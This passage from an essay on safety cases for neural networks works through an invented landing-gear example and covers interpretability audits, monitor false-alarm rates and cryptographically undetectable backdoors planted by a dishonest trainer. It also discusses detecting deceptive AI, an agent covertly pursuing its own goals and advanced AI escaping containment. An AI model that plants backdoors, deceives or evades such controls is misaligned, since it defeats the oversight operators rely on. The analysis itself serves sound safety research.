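In Christiano's main example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. Normally the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief holds a photograph in front of the lens, the camera still shows a diamond, but for a different reason.

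In the landing gear network, the warning normally stays off because the legs are locked or the aircraft is high or fast. At 80 knots with an unlocked leg, it stays off because of the neuron that responds to low speed. The monitoring program could flag this case even if nobody knew that the neuron existed. The safety case would then make a claim about the network and the monitoring program together. That claim requires a thorough account of the network's normal behaviour, but not of everything the network could do.

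If the trusted inputs include slow approaches on which the neuron was active but did no harm, the program may treat the neuron as normal. The monitor may also raise too many false alarms. If it flags one in 1,000 harmless outputs, and a dangerous mechanism acts on one input in 100,000, the operators get about 100 false alarms for every real one. That may be acceptable if a simple backup can take over, but not if a person has to investigate each alarm.

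### Bounding the unexplained part

Analysts do not need to know what a component does if they can show that it does too little to matter. Suppose the landing gear warning comes on when the network's output is above 0. Two of the ten middle neurons carry out the leg check and add 6 when a leg is unlocked and the aircraft is low. Nobody has explained the other eight, but the weights and the ranges of the sensors limit what they can do. Seven of them can subtract at most 0.4 each, or 2.8 altogether. The eighth subtracts 0.6 for every knot below 90, and the speed sensor can report values as low as 60, so it can subtract 18. In the worst case the output is

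6 − 2.8 − 18 = −14.8

The check can be overridden, and the calculation shows which neuron is responsible. If the team removes that neuron, the worst case is 6 − 2.8 = 3.2, so the remaining seven neurons cannot suppress the warning.

This is the most efficient way to support a claim about bypasses, but it works poorly in larger networks, where worst-case limits quickly become too loose, as the work on compact proofs found. A less strict alternative is to estimate how likely a rare output is. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tried this on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), with outputs too rare to appear in ordinary samples. Searching for inputs that produce the rare output worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both worked better than random sampling.

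### A limit from cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an analyst, however careful, cannot always find a harmful mechanism, contrary to what all these proposals assume. In the paper's example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a network that approves loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden way to change the output. Anyone who buys the secret can get a loan by altering the last few digits of the requested amount.

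One of their constructions works with any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that is easy to check but that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered digits act as a signature on the rest of the application. Without the key, the bank cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored network differs from the original. But this guarantee holds only if the bank is limited to sending the network inputs and seeing its answers. An analyst who reads the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

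Their other constructions remain undetectable even to someone who inspects the weights, but they apply only to two simple kinds of network. The company trains on the agreed data with the agreed method and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient method can tell the result from an honestly trained network, even with the weights, the data and those random numbers. It follows that no efficient test can reliably certify that such a network has no backdoor, because a test that passed honestly trained networks and failed backdoored ones would be able to tell them apart.

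These proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and AI-assisted research in 2026 weakened some cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards institute.

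| Construction | Assumption | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier, judged by its answers | A secure signature scheme exists. | It stands. HAWK is only one scheme, and NIST's post-quantum standards include others. |
| Random Fourier features, with the weights visible | Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. | It probably stands. NIST's main post-quantum standards also rely on lattice problems. But Anthropic has published separate papers on lattice cryptography, which the joint statement calls unrelated without assessing this assumption. |
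| Networks with one hidden layer, with the weights visible | Finding a hidden cluster in a random network of connections is hard. | Neither announcement concerns this problem, which does not protect internet traffic. |

The theorem is about a dishonest trainer, and ordinary training is unlikely to hide anything so well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, explains why this is so for backdoors that enter only through the labels of training examples. If training can teach a network the trigger rule from 5,000 labeled examples, a defender with 5,000 such examples can run the same training and recover the rule. Training cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically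 hard.

Unwanted behaviour that a network learns from its data by accident is closer to this case. But Kaneko's result covers recovering the rule, not detecting that one exists. The defender needs examples of the trigger, and an assessor who does not suspect a backdoor has none.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could supply the random numbers itself and require a proof that the company ran the agreed training correctly. Such a record, made during training, can rule out tampering that a later reconstruction cannot. This works if the company provides only computing power, but is much harder if it also provides the expertise.

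### Eight requirements for an audit

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, sets eight requirements for an audit that regulators could use. They cover the following work:

- Experts in the field of use, such as doctors, define the safety properties.
- Technical auditors locate the relevant circuits and validate them.
- The auditors translate their explanations into the experts' terms and estimate how much the explanations cover.
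- After any correction, they verify that it lasts and check for side effects.

According to the paper, current methods fail on two of the eight: finding circuits automatically at scale, and translating them faithfully into the experts' concepts with measured coverage. Both failures matter most for claims about bypasses and absence, because nobody can examine enough of a large model without automatic methods or know what remains unexplained without a coverage figure. As the landing gear example shows, a single average would not be enough. The figure would have to be reported with the inputs it covers and how badly the explanation can fail on them.

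Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a research programme with similar stages and shows why translation is difficult. In the paper's example, a neuron in a medical model is active for a 72-year-old patient. It might respond to age, to risk factors in general, or to any number above 50. Auditors would distinguish these by testing a young patient with many risk factors and an old one with few. If they wrongly conclude that the neuron responds to age and remove it to correct an age bias, they also remove legitimate judgements about risk.

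Another of Barez's examples unintentionally shows why the experts must come first. A patient is coughing and breathless after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. According to the explanation, the model was wrong to ignore jet lag. Many doctors would worry more about a blood clot in the lungs, a known danger after long flights.

Yavuz found separate groups of neurons that could each change the same answer alone, so a successful correction at one location doesn't rule out others. Barez's further claim that a successful correction shows the auditors located the problem correctly is therefore too strong.

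### Whether full explanation is the right aim

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the field could mature in time to be useful. In a few years, researchers had progressed from studying single neurons to identifying millions of features and the first circuits in commercial models. Amodei expected something like a brain scan for AI within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But extremely capable AI might arrive first, so Amodei called for more researchers, for companies to disclose their safety practices, and for export controls on chips to gain time.

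Newer methods for turning internal states into words show real progress since then. However, the most successful tool on *AuditBench* did not use the model's internals. Detecting most problems would also not be enough to support a claim that a model has none.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that full explanation is the wrong goal. A large model may take up a terabyte, and an explanation short enough for a person to understand would have to leave out nearly all of it. They pointed to years of disappointing results from methods that had seemed promising, including sparse autoencoders, and argued that researchers should study complex systems from the top down. They preferred to identify and control large-scale patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

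The size of models is a strong argument against a complete account that one person could understand. It is a weaker argument against an account that computers check, and it hardly affects local claims, because testing one circuit doesn't require understanding the whole model. The top-down approach doesn't support claims that something is absent from a model either, because a pattern for honesty may not capture every way of being dishonest.

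Neel Nanda, who led the 2023 study of modular addition and now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, took a position between these in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda argued that neither internal nor behavioural methods are likely to show with high reliability that an advanced model is safe, but that interpretability is still worth having as one safeguard among several because it can catch some problems that other methods miss.

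How much an internal check adds to a behavioural test depends on whether the two fail on the same models. If each misses 40% of dangerous models and their failures are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If they miss the same models, that figure is 40%. Olah raised a version of this concern about using AI to automate interpretability, which could make interpretability's failures more correlated with those of other safety methods.

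Nanda's position currently fits the evidence best, and it limits what developers can claim. The UK's AI Security Institute distinguishes between safety cases that use interpretability only to detect misalignment and those that also use it to remove misalignment. Incomplete detection can still add to other evidence, provided the safety case doesn't treat a failure to find misalignment as proof that there is none.

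*Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance, proposes a similarly modest goal for 2028. A developer's submission under the EU's AI Act could include a certificate from a 72-hour audit in a secure computing environment. The certificate would report how well a probe separates two kinds of internal state and how much an ablation changes the output, and it would include a code identifying that environment. These results could support a claim that a particular mechanism performs a check, but not a claim that nothing can bypass the check.

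## Analysis of assurance practice: how trustworthy the reconstruction must be

Suppose a developer submits the landing gear network for approval and claims that two of its ten middle neurons detect whether a leg is unlocked. The claim is narrow, but an assessor still has to decide whether to believe the analysts who made it. In an ordinary project, the assessor would ask which tools they used, who checked their work and which version of the product they examined.

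### Qualifying the tools

Aviation engineers leave much of their checking to software tools. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, sets out how to show that a tool is reliable enough. According to Rapita Systems, a company that sells such tools, a tool needs qualification when developers use it to achieve a DO-178C objective and nobody verifies its output. Qualification levels run from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

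| What the tool could do | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error, because its output becomes part of the airborne software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Miss an error, when developers also use it to justify dropping or reducing other work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Miss an error | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The FAA accepts DO-330 as one way to comply with its rules but does not require it. According to AdaCore, the document is not specific to aviation, and each industry has to define its own criteria for applying it. Regulators could therefore extend it to interpretability tools. A program that searches for circuits would belong in the second row if the developer used its results to justify running fewer tests. A program that deletes the neuron responding to low speed would belong in the first row, because it changes the weights used in flight.

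Analysts can avoid some of this work by verifying the tool's output. If the tool identifies two neurons as the leg check, analysts can confirm this by intervening on the network. They can't do the same for neurons the tool missed, so qualification matters most when the safety case claims that nothing else affects the warning.

Researchers currently test interpretability tools on networks with planted circuits, but the ranking of methods in the *MIB* benchmark changed from one network to another. In aviation, tools are qualified for a particular project against written requirements. For an interpretability tool, a suitable requirement might be "list every neuron that can change the output by more than 0.5". An average benchmark score does not show that a tool meets this requirement.

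### A second team

At the more critical software levels, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to do some of the verification. The equivalent for a circuit would be to have a second team analyse the same network without seeing the first team's answer.

Later teams have corrected careful explanations of neural networks. Barez and colleagues describe a case involving small networks trained on group operations, such as modular addition or combining two shuffles of a pack of cards into one. In 2023 researchers explained the algorithm these networks learn. Another team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025 a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete and gave a broader account that covers both.

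Such checks are not yet routine. Barez and colleagues report that findings can vary a lot with seemingly irrelevant choices, and that papers often include too little detail about reproducibility. The assessor also has to define what counts as the same result, since two competent teams may attribute the same behaviour to different components. It would be fairer to compare the predictions of each team's explanation than the components it names.

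### Predictions before interventions

For the leg check, the analysts could write down two predictions. If they copy the activity of the two neurons from an approach with an unlocked leg into an otherwise identical approach with all legs locked, the warning will come on. If they copy the activity of any other two neurons instead, it will stay off.

The order matters because ten neurons form 45 pairs. If a team tried every pair on a few approaches, and each useless pair had a 5% chance of seeming to work by accident, about two such pairs would look like a leg check. Naming the pair first removes most of this risk.

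Intervening on networks is standard practice, but Barez and colleagues complain that papers often report carefully selected examples and may omit failures. They recommend that researchers first define the behaviour and the criteria for success, then compare the method with simple baselines, but they do not ask researchers to file predictions with anyone. In Anthropic's study of addition, one unexpected answer would have counted as a miss if the researchers had filed a prediction beforehand.

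### What the explanation leaves out

According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. They consider false confidence possibly the most insidious risk of interpretability. In their example, a safety team reviews the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that causes deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. But the team did not review features with harmless descriptions, which may also contribute to deception.

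Barez and colleagues want every analysis to state what it covered. If analysts search only the components with the highest estimated influence and find no deception circuit, they should claim only that they found none among those components.

For the landing gear network, the list of unexplained parts might contain seven neurons, each able to subtract at most 0.4 from the output. The error nodes in Anthropic's attribution graphs are a rough equivalent, but they don't come with a limit on the harm they could cause on other prompts, and the assessor needs that limit most.

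### When the model changes

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can change every weight. Barez and colleagues cite research suggesting that safety training often suppresses a capability without removing it, and that later fine-tuning on an unrelated task can bring it back. An accurate account of how a model refuses dangerous requests might therefore stop being true after a customer fine-tunes the model for accounting.

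They want regulators to re-evaluate earlier analyses when the analysis tools improve or a developer fine-tunes the model. The developer could begin by testing the filed predictions on the new version. If one fails, the explanation is out of date. If they all hold, the old mechanism still works, but training may have added another that bypasses it, so analysts also have to update the list of unexplained parts.

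OpenAI's researchers found the "toxic persona" feature by comparing a model before and after harmful training. This comparison shows what changed, but developers would also need to check whether each old explanation still holds. Feakins and colleagues note that established industries maintain a safety case until the system is decommissioned.

### Five measures of an explanation

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating every interpretability method on five dimensions. The examples below are invented.

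| Dimension | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the estimated effects of components match their measured effects? | The tool estimates that the leg check adds 6, and an intervention confirms it. |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | The leg check clearly affects the output in 98% of test cases with an unlocked leg. |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Five runs with different random seeds name the same two neurons. |
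| Causal validity | Are the components necessary and sufficient, and do they affect little else? | Without the two neurons the warning stays off, and they can switch it on without the other eight. |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict or repair the network? | Assessors predict 90% of new cases correctly with it and 70% without it. |

The framework would make it harder to publish only the favourable score, but most of its five measures are averages over test cases. If the tests include few slow approaches, an explanation that omits the neuron responding to low speed could score well on all five. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge that the thresholds for success may be arbitrary and that a full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies.

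### Searching for defeaters

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a stricter way to write safety cases. Each step of the argument should be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. This can require more evidence, because writers have to support premises that a looser argument would leave unstated.

Take the claim that the network warns the crew whenever the aircraft is low and slow with a leg unlocked. After the team has removed the neuron that responds to low speed, the argument could run as follows:

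1. The warning comes on when the output is above 0.
2. In these conditions, the leg check adds at least 6.
3. The other seven neurons together subtract at most 2.8.
4. The output is therefore at least 3.2, so the warning comes on.

The assurance case's writers and critics then search for defeaters, or reasons for doubt. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds.

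| Kind of defeater | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting: the claim may be false | One neuron suppresses the warning at low speed. | The team removes the neuron and recalculates the limit. |
| Undermining: the evidence may be unreliable | Analysts measured the 6 only with the left leg unlocked. | They calculate the minimum for every leg from the weights. |
| Undercutting: the conclusion may not follow | A broken speed sensor reports 0 knots, which is outside the range used to calculate the 2.8. | A separate program rejects impossible readings, or the doubt remains. |

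An assurance case is complete only once someone has accepted any doubts that remain. The number of doubts resolved is a poor measure of confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means that nine of ten defeaters (doubts about the case) are resolved, but nothing defines how much confidence each one adds. Authors could also list trivial doubts just to dismiss them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore proposes recording why somebody raised or dismissed each doubt, what they assumed and how serious the doubt is.

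Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, estimated how certain each part of an argument has to be. They applied Assurance 2.0 to a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, because

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

A circuit explanation used as one of the seven components would need the same certainty. The calculation assumes that all seven components must hold and that they are independent, so a claim with several separate lines of support could tolerate weaker evidence. The paper also recommends bringing in outside challengers explicitly tasked with finding flaws.

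In a large language model, limits like the one in the third step are usually too loose to help, so the possibility of a bypass remains an open defeater, however well the analysts have tested the circuit itself.

### Explanations that AI models write

Large models have too many features for people to describe by hand, so AI models usually write the descriptions. Researchers score each description by how well it predicts the feature's activity on new texts. In the study by Heap and colleagues, this measure did not separate trained networks from random ones.

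A label can score highly and still be wrong in the cases that matter. Suppose an AI model labels the brightness feature in the runway detector "runway". The test set contains 60 sunlit runways, 35 dark fields, three wet runways at dusk and two sunlit farm roads. The label predicts the feature correctly on all the sunlit runways and dark fields, so it scores 95%, but it is wrong on every wet runway and farm road.

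Barez and colleagues warn that a labelling model can repeat the same error across every feature it describes, and that its apparent thoroughness may lead researchers to trust it too much. They suggest that experts review a random sample, for example 5% of the explanations, without knowing which ones the automated checks have flagged. Auditors should also test some labels by intervention and plant features designed to fool the labelling model. Regulators should treat a label as a hypothesis until it has passed human or causal checks.

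Checking 5% of the labels in Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million features would mean checking 1.7 million labels, or about 14 years of work for one person at a minute each. Checking a few thousand would be enough to estimate the error rate, but nearly all the wrong labels would stay in the record.

### Whether anyone understands the case

Accurate labels can still make up a record that nobody understands. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) warns that automated tools can produce coherent safety documents while the people responsible understand less and less. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

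*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a way to make this visible. One document justifies treating the available understanding as sufficient for the decision. In another, the decision-maker states what they personally grasp and where they rely on someone else's judgement, and gives reasons.

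The first document has to identify simplifications that are false but what the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "true enough". Describing the leg check as if the other seven neurons did nothing is false, but true enough because they can subtract at most 2.8 from 6. If the neuron that responds to low speed were still there, the same simplification would be true enough at 140 knots but not at 80.

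The second document includes tests of whether the decision-maker can reason about the case, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. For the landing gear network, they might have to explain the leg check without an AI assistant, predict what a broken speed sensor would do, and find the flaw in a plausible machine-written argument. They also list what they don't understand and note whether the decision depends on it. For example, not knowing why a neuron responds to height is acceptable if that neuron can subtract at most 0.4.

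Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two cases. In the first, a team of four spent 12 weeks playing roles at RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work beside people. RobotCorp wanted an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software, and the team studied the risk that the agent would covertly pursue its own goals. They started from Google DeepMind's safety case, but its claim covered use inside Google, under Google's oversight. Reviewers also took the harm in that claim to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.

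The team responded by adding controls around the agent and changing the company's decision from whether to approve deployment to whether to invest in developing the controls further. Any model update would require revalidation before the agent could add code to the product again. Writing the personal statements also made team members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to write.

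This shows that the method can change a design and expose ignorance, but not that it identifies people who understand a case, because nobody took the tests the team devised. The evidence for the new controls also did not exist yet, and the trial included no comparison with a team using ordinary methods. The second trial only sketched how the method might apply to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superhuman AI, though the sketch did identify weakly justified parts of that argument.

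### Trusting the surrounding system instead

Bloomfield and John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, doubt that assessors should rely on explanations of a network at all. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they argue that classical assurance needs a near-complete understanding of critical components, which is infeasible for machine learning, so developers should trust machine-learning components as little as possible. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they recommend treating these components as untrusted black boxes and having other parts of the system check or guard them during use.

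For the runway detector, a guard could compare the reported runway with the aircraft's GPS position and a map of airports. If they don't match, the system ignores the detector and alerts the pilot. The guard would reject most farm roads mistaken for runways, even if nobody knew that the network responds to brightness. Engineers could assure the guard by conventional means, with requirements they can trace to code.

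This is the better basis for a safety case whenever a simple guard exists. For the landing gear warning, however, a few lines of ordinary code could do the whole job, so a guard would make the network unnecessary. At the other extreme, Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is hard even to specify correct behaviour for a general-purpose language model, and that checking it will probably require more AI. Barrett and colleagues add that the controls around highly advanced AI may also be insufficient, since it may escape the restricted environments meant to contain it.

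Evidence about mechanisms can still help engineers choose the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby want guards that differ from the components they check, so that one weakness does not make both fail. If analysts know that the runway detector depends on brightness, they can advise against guarding it with a second camera network trained on the same sunny photographs. A wrong explanation would do less damage here than in an argument that relied on the circuit alone, provided the team also tests the guard at dusk.
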